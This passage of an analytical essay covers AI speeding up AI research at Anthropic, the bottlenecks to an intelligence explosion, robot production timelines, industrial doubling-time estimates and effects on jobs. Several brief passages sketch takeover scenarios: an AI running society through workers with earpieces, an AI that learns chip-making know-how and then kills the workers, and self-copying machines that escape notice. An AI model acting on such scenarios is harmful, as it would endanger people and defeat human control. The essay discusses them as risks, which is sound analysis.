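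That figure depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

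Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Also, the index measures well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower. Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

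To double the pace of progress, AI must speed up the researchers themselves by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. A model's abilities depend on both chips and software. If growth in chips has not sped up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better software takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
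3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's guess, but neither number is a measurement. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed-up needed to double overall progress at only about fivefold, but also quotes an earlier claim from Anthropic that implies it is around fortyfold. Because these estimates differ so much, surveys of how productive employees feel are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

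A doubling also falls short of runaway acceleration. Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, though newer systems are probably getting close. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the trend covers only one year at one company and could easily change.

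Even so, people have already had trouble keeping up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has doubled the pace of progress. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought METR's evidence showed it had already done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but suggested that those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic was then moving at about twice its earlier pace.

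### What could slow the software loop?

The most serious obstacle to such a speedup may be a shortage of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a combination of thinking and computing. If a laboratory has enough chips for a hundred experiments a week, having ten times as many ideas won't let it run a thousand. It can choose better experiments, but the gain from choosing well has a limit.

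Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. The little data available suggest that a software intelligence explosion could not happen if experiments had to grow along with the largest training runs. It might still happen if researchers could use small experiments to predict what works in large models, which they can already do to some extent. AI might also get better at such predictions.

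The AI researchers would need chips too. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's existing chips for running models could support the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, with a range from two million to 200 million. They get this by dividing the roughly ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that OpenAI can generate each day by the 500,000 that a model might use for one day of research. But OpenAI also needs chips to serve its customers, and a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

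The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, but people disagree about how far huge numbers of researchers could overcome them. AI companies have used up some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that research gets harder, but argues that it would be strange if hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers made almost no difference. That seems right for the first few doublings, but it doesn't establish that progress would keep accelerating after them.

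Data could also be a bottleneck, though much less in some fields than in others. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. Biology depends more on slow, expensive real-world experiments. An explosion might therefore produce AI that is extraordinary at programming but only somewhat better at medicine, and it might do little for robot hands.

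Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the company Mechanize, think that automating work across the whole economy matters more than automating AI research. AI research depends on the wider economy for chips, electricity and money, so shortages of these might soon slow down even brilliant automated researchers. If Erdil and Besiroglu are right, mastering software first is less dangerous than it seems, because the output of factories and power stations would limit how fast AI improves.

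Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence against this view, since it happened without faster growth in training compute and without robots. But AI research could speed up for a year or two and then run short of chips. In Forethought's similar "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then improves more slowly until better chips and new factories arrive. The early burst could still produce AI that people are unable to control, even if later progress took decades.

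### Who would control an intelligence explosion?

A software intelligence explosion needs only existing chips and good algorithms. Most of those chips and most leading AI companies are in the United States, so Forethought expects such an explosion to begin there. It warns that one country or even one company could end up with most of the power.

Control would be less concentrated if progress also needed better chips, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have important parts of that industry. If progress needed many more chips, the owners of mines, building firms and power stations would have influence too. China and the Gulf states could then play a larger part, since they can expand their industry quickly.

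Acceleration also makes a small lead more valuable. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best models with publicly available weights are about four months behind the best private ones. If the leading company sped up tenfold, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. A competitor could catch up by copying or stealing the new methods, but it might not know how far behind it was, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

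Chan and colleagues argue that courts, rival companies and other governments can restrain a powerful organisation only while it cannot vastly outthink them. This makes a software-only explosion especially worrying. The company behind it would still depend on people for physical work, and its government would still need soldiers until robots could replace them. But those people would be dealing with an organisation that could plan far better than they could.

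Sharing control more evenly could make AI more dangerous in some ways. A regulator could supervise one company more easily than a hundred, and a few participants could agree to slow down more easily than many. Forethought also suggests that authoritarian countries might have an advantage in an explosion that depends on rapid building. Factories do seem to spread power, but the additional people who gain it might use it badly.

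### Would robotics-first delay the loop or give it more chips?

If AI mastered robotics first and remained weak at programming and research, the software loop could not run without people, so this kind of explosion would not happen during that time. Society could also gain factories and hospitals that respond faster to a new disease. People would get some practice managing capable machines, although working with fruit-picking robots would prepare them poorly for managing an AI that designs its own successor.

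Meanwhile, robots could build data centres, power stations and chip factories. If the world had ten times as many chips as it otherwise would when AI mastered research, ten times as many AI researchers could start work on the first day. At r = 1.2, the ten doublings that took about two years in the earlier example would in theory take about two and a half months. Training time would make progress slower than that, but the extra chips would also make a shortage of chips for experiments less likely.

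This overstates the danger in one respect. Human researchers would have used the extra chips during the delay and found many of the easier improvements themselves. The AI researchers would then start with harder problems and have less left to discover.

The extra chips could also shorten the delay. AI has improved partly because companies trained it on more chips, so it might master computer work sooner if robots built more of them. The length of the robotics-first period would then depend on what people let the robots build. If the robots built homes and farms but few chip factories, people would gain years without making the eventual explosion much faster. But chips are so profitable that companies would probably want to put robots to work on them early.

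## How soon would robots catch up?

AI's dependence on people for physical work restrains it only until robots can do that work. If robots catch up within six months of AI mastering computer work, governments will barely have started discussing the change. If they take thirty years, people will spend whole careers in the trades while AI does nearly all the office work. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts differ by at least forty years.

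For robots to catch up, AI has to learn to control machines well, and factories have to make enough of them. AI could learn this suddenly, but building a million robots would take time because they need motors, gears and factory space. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, argues that robot technology also improves more slowly than AI algorithms, with its efficiency doubling perhaps every one to four years rather than every year or less. Even if AI mastered computer work and physical work on the same day, it would still need people until there were enough robots.

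### Could an AI that does every remote job also run machines?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, expects AI to learn physical work soon after it masters remote work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Such an AI could do every job that people do remotely, including mechanical engineering and animation. Those jobs require reasoning about space, reacting in real time and predicting how objects will move, and Binder argues that an AI with these skills could also operate machinery.

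He doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and also perform surgery and build underwater structures by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and no sense of touch. An AI might not need fingers, since a factory could mount a drill directly on the robot's arm.

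If steering a robot from another room counts as a remote job, Binder's conclusion is true almost by definition. But an AI could do nearly all ordinary computer work and still be bad at that job. It can spend a minute thinking about an invoice, but it has only a fraction of a second to tighten a robot hand's grip before a glass falls. General models became much better at controlling robot arms in autumn 2026 as they improved at other things, which supports Binder. However, the most impressive scores came from simulated arms, which don't wear out.

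### Why might hands, repairs and know-how take longer?

Lee's doubts are mostly about robot bodies. In the debate, he and Cotra discuss his earlier remark that AI might be clever enough to run everything within ten years but would not have enough bodies to do it. He says dancing is fairly easy for robots because it is "just physics", while picking something up without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right amount of force.

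Brooks, who thinks robots cannot learn dexterity without a sense of touch, calls the idea of humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He still expects plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither people nor today's models. He therefore objects to current designs and training methods, and his view is compatible with a gap of ten or fifteen years.

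Lee worries about durability as much as dexterity. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

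Lee also gives a cautionary example. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and low profits held them back. The example is weaker evidence about a robot that could do most warehouse or factory jobs, because investors would spend far more to solve that robot's problems than to improve lunch delivery.

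Robots would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan's chip factories know things like which settings prevent a certain fault in a certain machine, and an AI could not learn these things from manuals. Cotra replies that companies could train AI on these jobs, since demand for chips is growing faster than factories can meet it, and that a sufficiently capable AI could start badly and learn by trial and error. Lee is less sure that automation would be so profitable. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix the machines, in which case extra robot hands would not replace the missing expertise.

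This know-how does more to protect people from being wiped out than to delay robots. Lee's suggestion that restarting the chip industry might take decades assumes that all its workers have disappeared. Until robots catch up, those workers would still be doing their jobs, so an AI could watch them, question them and record what they did. If it killed them first, it could no longer learn from them in this way.

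### What are the three stages of an industrial explosion?

Once machines can build more machines without human labour, physical production could grow faster and faster. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. It expects people to do most of the physical work at first, followed by self-building factories and eventually very small machines.

AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs no better robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would advise them as they worked, redesign whole production processes and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates how much more they could produce:

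| Source of the increase | Factor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

Multiplying the factors gives twelve, which Forethought rounds to about ten because the estimates are so rough. Even ten looks high. The best firms are probably ahead partly because they employ the best workers, so the first two factors overlap. If they overlapped completely and no office workers changed jobs, output would only triple. Ten times as much output would also require far more steel and electricity, which good advice alone cannot provide. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices also gives little support for such a large gain.

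This gain happens only once, whatever its size, because people can only work so efficiently. But the stage could last a long time. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people would refuse. The cameras could also shorten the wait for robots by recording how people do physical work, data that robot makers lack.

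Growth could continue for much longer once a group of factories can reproduce everything in it, including the factories themselves. One factory might make motors and another the machines that make motors, with no single robot copying itself. Robots would also become cheaper as factories gained experience making them, so the same factories could make more. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

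Suppose it takes three doublings to halve the doubling time, as in the economy as a whole, and that each halving happens all at once. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The world would then have 512 times as many robots after five years and three months.

Forethought's last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build almost anything. Small things are generally quicker to make, and small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought treats days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for robots. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* uses similar comparisons to suggest that a machine economy might copy itself every few months. These comparisons show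 that fast reproduction is physically possible, but insects only produce more insects, and nobody knows how to make something that reproduces as fast and can also build things like power stations.

### How long would robots take to double?

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but people built those robots. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how much faster the number could double if robots and AI did all the work.

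One way to estimate the doubling time of factories is to divide their value by the value they add each year. Value added is the value of a factory's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year in the form of new equipment, it can produce the equivalent of itself in a year.

Forethought applies this to US manufacturing in 2022, but it prints $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added where it must mean trillions. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis counted $2,684.5 billion of value added that year, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025). CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives $5,464.2 billion for manufacturers' buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. The doubling time is then

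$5,464.2 billion ÷ $2,684.5 billion a year ≈ 2.0 years.

The misprint affects both numbers equally, so it doesn't change the answer. Forethought then cuts the estimate to a year or less, mainly by guessing that AI could manage factories so well that they would double two to four times as fast. Without that guess, the estimate would stay near two years. The calculation also leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

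The other way is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot could work three times as many hours and get twice as much done in each, so it would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

But this price assumes that the factories already exist. Manufacturers might spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production, but if the robot population doubled in one year, that year's production would have to cover the full cost of the new factories. Building a factory in weeks, if it is possible at all, would also cost far more than building it in a year or two. Forethought raises the estimate to one or two years for these reasons, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would replace expensive designers and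 managers. Later in the same note, it says a few years is likely. The evidence seems too rough to choose between one year and three.

The same figures can test Lee's concern about repairs. A robot that does $240,000 of work a year does about $4,600 a week. If its elbow failed every week and each repair cost $1,000 and a day's work, the robot would take about eight months to pay for itself instead of five. If each repair cost $4,000, it would never pay for itself. Frequent breakdowns are therefore tolerable as long as repairs are cheap, and robots that repair other robots could lower the cost.

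### What do the accounts of 402 industries show?

Binder replaces these shortcuts with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. A steelworks needs ore, coal and electricity, and a machine maker needs steel and electronics. Building a new steelworks also takes concrete and machines. Binder takes the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and adds the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. He then replaces all the workers with robots and computers and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

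The calculation is easiest to follow with a single industry. For each dollar of yearly output, let a be the cost of the materials and energy it uses up, d the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and k the value of the equipment it needs. Whatever remains goes into expansion, so the yearly growth rate is

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k,

and the doubling time is about 0.69 ÷ g. Suppose the industry uses 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and needs 90 cents of equipment. It can grow at a rate of 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56 a year, which doubles its output in about 15 months.

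With hundreds of industries, a, d and k become large tables, and the calculation also finds the mix of industries that grows fastest. Binder calculates that this mix would double in size about once a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would be little use without people to work in them.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), shows how the result changes as the assumptions become more realistic. It uses 398 industries rather than 402. The figures below assume factories run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

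| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and computing costs money too | 11 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months |
| New buildings and equipment take time to start work | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months |

The price of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 11 months to about 18. Expensive robot hands would therefore not prevent rapid growth, as long as they worked and were durable. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that growth could be faster than this, because production without people would need less equipment and fewer services, such as workers' lunches.

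None of this answers Lee, because the model assumes that robots can do every job. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), remarked that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the tables are good evidence that a fully automated economy could double in a year or two but contain no information about when a plumber's work could be automated.

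Averages can also hide a shortage of one crucial product. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chips might be the main obstacle because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend much more on them. But he had not studied the question in detail, and accepted that the tables might hide the problem inside a larger industry.

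Binder has an answer to Lee's point about the last 1% of each job. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. The real limit would be lower, because many of those workers would have to retrain or move.

If Binder is right about this, an industrial explosion could happen while AI still depended on people. Those last tasks could keep some people indispensable for years after robots had taken over most of the work.

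### How long would it take to get from today's few robots to enough?

A small starting number delays even very fast growth. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots a year and double their output every year. After ten years they make

10,000 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240,000 robots a year,

so it takes a decade to pass 10 million a year. It would take five years if output doubled every six months, and twenty if it doubled every two years. Recent shipments suggest that the world already makes about 50,000 a year, which would save a little over two years in the yearly example.

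Robots would become cheaper to make as production grew. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, estimates that a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 to make and that each doubling of output might cut the cost by 20%. At that rate, ten doublings would bring it down to about $11,000. Todd notes that reductions in other industries range from 5% to 40% per doubling, and at 5% the robot would still cost about $60,000 after ten doublings.

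The yearly example assumes that robot makers have to grow from their own tiny base. If robots suddenly became useful, carmakers and other manufacturers could switch to making them. Denain and Rivière (2026) examined how this might work in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI. They found that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and had been doubling output every six months. They don't trust that trend, because the numbers are so small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of robot arms, a much older product, doubles only about every eight years.

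Production can grow much faster when demand jumps, as it does in wartime. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and government money.

New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other products use them. Lee's concern about hands also applies to supply, because more complex hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

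Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary human engineers run the expansion and that robots do not yet help much to build other robots. Reaching 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people in the factories.

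The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the whole economy's transition. Growth starts slowly because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods but too few of the machines that make other machines. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of US output to 17%. Electricity is especially slow to expand because power stations need so much equipment. Electricity supply would take about four years to double, and about two more to double again.

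| Estimate | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple yearly doubling | 10,000 robots a year | 10 million a year after ten years |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand surges at the end of 2027 | 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030 |
| Binder | AI and robots can already replace every worker | About 20 million robots in total after four years |

Binder's model assumes a planner who always invests in whatever will make the economy grow fastest. Real companies would build the wrong factories, wait for permits and compete for the same gears. Denain and Rivière's estimate is a useful check because it starts from the parts and factories that robots need. They still found that robot production could reach millions a year within about three years.

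A few million robots would be far too few to replace everyone who does physical work. Suppose factories make 10 million in the third year after robots become capable, and output doubles every year after that. The total would pass 100 million in the sixth year and a billion in the ninth. By then, any jobs that still needed people would need them for reasons other than a shortage of robots.

### Why do Cotra and Lee disagree by decades?

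Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, possibly sooner. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Self-sufficiency is a later milestone than robots being able to do most physical work.

Manufacturing speed explains only a small part of the difference. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from the first robot that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. That is only about a decade longer than the six to nine years in the example above. His median of fifty years suggests that he expects the first such robot, or the automation of the last few tasks, to take thirty or forty years.

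Cotra expects a much shorter wait because she thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. The *RoboDojo* results support her view for short tasks, since people steering the same arms succeeded every time. But a trial of a few minutes can't show whether an arm would survive a year in a mine, and Lee's argument depends heavily on that kind of durability.

Cotra and Lee also expect different kinds of robot to do the work. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will learn many jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays and programs from the same broad training. Lee expects companies to prefer cheap specialised machines working alongside people, because a fixed robot doesn't need legs if someone brings it the parts. If Lee is right, most factories could be highly automated while AI remained far from self-sufficient.

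Finally, Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI could skip ordinary robots. A superintelligent AI in a data centre might direct people and machines in laboratories until they produced tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Someone tracking the number of robots would not see this coming. Lee thinks a new technology of this kind could take decades to develop. There is almost no direct evidence on this question, but a software intelligence explosion would make Cotra's view more plausible.

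Each of them said what they could observe in the next two or three years that would change their mind. Cotra would expect a longer wait if general-purpose robotics stopped improving, or if robots and other machines were not taking over more of the work in chip factories and power stations. She also wants to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand. If it could, the obstacle would be a lack of demand, which is much easier to overcome than a lack of knowledge.

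Lee would expect robots to catch up sooner if humanoids quickly became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair. The robots would not need excellent hands, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people would remain essential.

The evidence since the debate favours Cotra on robot control, because general models improved so much in autumn 2026. Humanoid shipments have also risen quickly, as Lee said they would if he were wrong. But records of how long robots last in paid jobs and how much their repairs cost would be a better test of his view.

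## What does each order do to jobs and to people's bargaining power?

Robots could catch up within a few years if Cotra is right, or take decades if Lee is. Either way, people will have to earn a living in the meantime. The order in which AI masters computer work and physical work affects who loses their jobs first, how suddenly, and what they can still do to make employers and governments listen.

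### How quickly could each order take jobs away?

A firm can install a new AI model on all its computers in a day, but it can't reorganise itself that quickly. Managers have to choose which tasks to hand over, connect the AI to old records, check its work and consider who pays for its mistakes. Clients can sue an accounting firm over a wrong tax return, so the firm may keep accountants to check and sign every return even if AI does the rest.

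Other rules encourage firms to automate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that employers have to follow minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for human workers, but have few such obligations for AI.

Robots spread more slowly because somebody has to build, deliver, install and repair each one. Suppose again that factories make 10 million robots in the third year after robots become capable. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of three people, that year's robots would replace 30 million workers, or less than 1% of the world's total. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so employers could adjust by hiring fewer newcomers. But if robot output doubled every year, then two years later robots would be replacing workers faster than workers retired.

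AI could take over office work much faster. In *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says it wants the European Union to test how its welfare and tax systems would cope with a severe scenario in which AI becomes able to do half of all knowledge work within three to five years. AI would become able to do another 10% to 17% of that work each year, at least four times the rate at which workers retire. Firms would take longer to adopt the technology, but even at half that speed, retirements alone would not be enough to avoid layoffs.

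In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects AI to affect jobs in two phases. AI first takes over particular tasks, as earlier machines did, and people move to other tasks or industries. Later it becomes so independent and general that there are too few other jobs to move to. Leicht guesses that the second phase will begin about five years after the first, partly because AI will have trouble dealing with the physical world. If he is right, people will have time to adjust partly because AI masters physical work later than computer work.

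### What has happened to office jobs so far?

The United States has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, according to researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that works on retraining (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Extending that trend to the present gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual total of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

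The researchers doubt that AI explains the whole shortfall. Interest rates also rose, and many firms had overhired during the pandemic. The size of the shortfall also depends on the industries and trend a researcher chooses. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a shortfall of about 3 million jobs in one group of white-collar industries, and thought that even a generous reduction would leave 2 million.

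Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI could hardly have replaced many people by then, so it is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline. But these industries have continued to produce more with fewer workers, and AI may well have become a larger part of the reason since.

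In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

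The 19% is the employment gap between the two groups, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs to AI. If both groups started with 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would put the more exposed group at 89, and some of the missing 21 may have found work elsewhere. An earlier version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that firms mostly adjusted by employing fewer people rather than by paying them less, and that employment fell mainly where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

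The gap has grown from about 15% in July 2025, according to a Chinese article on the new version, 冷眸's *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026). The article also reports the researchers' cautions that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that part of it dates from before AI was in wide use, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers argue that higher interest rates reduce hiring in general but don't explain why it fell so much more for beginners.

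Government survey data look less worrying. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant increase, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, but they found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely. AI could be the cause, but according to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York think remote work has made firms reluctant to hire beginners because they are hard to train at a distance.

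These findings can all be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is missing from programmers' payroll records but is not unemployed. The evidence suggests that AI has made some office careers harder to enter, and that most people who can't enter them have so far found something else to do.

### Who would lose work first?

Young office workers are already the first affected in a software-first world, and a study of 923 US occupations suggests who might be next. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) divided these occupations into 2,087 activities, such as examining a crime scene, and used four language models to rate how well AI could do each activity and how much harm a mistake could cause. It then gave each task the score of its least automatable activity, and each occupation the average score of its tasks, weighted by importance.

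Data scientists had the highest exposure score, 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and editors scored 0.70. Roofers scored 0.02, while dishwashers and cement masons scored zero. Only 41 occupations scored 0.6 or more, and just over half scored below 0.3.

The low scores for physical trades partly result from the method. Gao and Huang gave a score of zero to any activity in which a mistake could injure or kill someone, however well AI might do it. They also asked about the AI agents of the next one to three years, not about capable robots, and the four models were small ones from 2024. The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to the start of a software-first world, but it doesn't show how long physical jobs such as dishwashing will last.

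The study offers some evidence that fear of liability slows automation. Gao and Huang had 31 experts rate a sample of the same activities. On those where the AI models' ratings differed most, experts in law and management rated the harm from a mistake at 2.86 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for the models. The gap suggests that people who might have to answer for a mistake are a little more cautious.

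The history of factory robots gives some idea of who would lose work first if robotics led. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some with many industries that were adopting robots, such as car making, and others with few. To separate the effect of robots from that of local conditions, they predicted each area's exposure from how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe.

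"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" estimates that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of Americans with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Because about 600 of every 1,000 adults have jobs, that means roughly two jobs lost for every 0.6 robots, or about three per robot. Factory workers without a degree suffered most. Those robots were mostly simple factory arms, so robots that could do most physical work would threaten many more occupations.

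Most young Americans without degrees have jobs that would be exposed to robotics. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* puts about 60% of them in service, farming, construction, factory and transport jobs, compared with 20% of young graduates. Another 29% are in professional, managerial and office support jobs, compared with 73% of graduates. The first workers affected would therefore have more education, and often more savings, if AI mastered software first than if it mastered physical manipulation first.

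Robots would probably arrive in rich countries first, because they save more money where wages are high. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. With labour at $1 an hour, the same robot would take almost three and a half years, and it might break down before then. Farm workers in the poorest countries could keep their jobs for longer, but they might have to compete with farms that had almost no labour costs.

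### Could office workers move into physical jobs?

Whether moving to a physical job means a pay cut depends on the job someone leaves. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, the median electrician about $62,000 and the median customer service representative about $43,000. At those medians, a developer who became an electrician would lose more than half their income, while a customer service representative would gain nearly half. Care work is easier to enter than electrical work, but the median home care aide earned only about $35,000.

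Training is a bigger obstacle than pay for many people. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. But about 60% of the growth is in the best-paid 40% of jobs, many of them in healthcare and construction.

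The Burning Glass Institute found that more than a third of the technician occupations that matter most to the UK's industrial plans already face severe shortages. But women do most clerical work, and they make up fewer than 5% of workers in 69% of the technician occupations with shortages. Many women who lose office jobs would therefore have to enter trades with few other women. Some office workers, men and women, would also be too old or unwell to climb ladders all day.

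Retraining is worthwhile only if the new job lasts. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. If AI masters computer work in 2030 and physical work in 2034, an office worker who started training in 2030 would qualify about when robots could do the job. There would not be enough robots to replace everyone at once, so the new electrician might still have several good years. But many people would reasonably decide not to start training. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment and warn that it speeds up automation, because a shortage of trained people gives firms another reason to buy machines.

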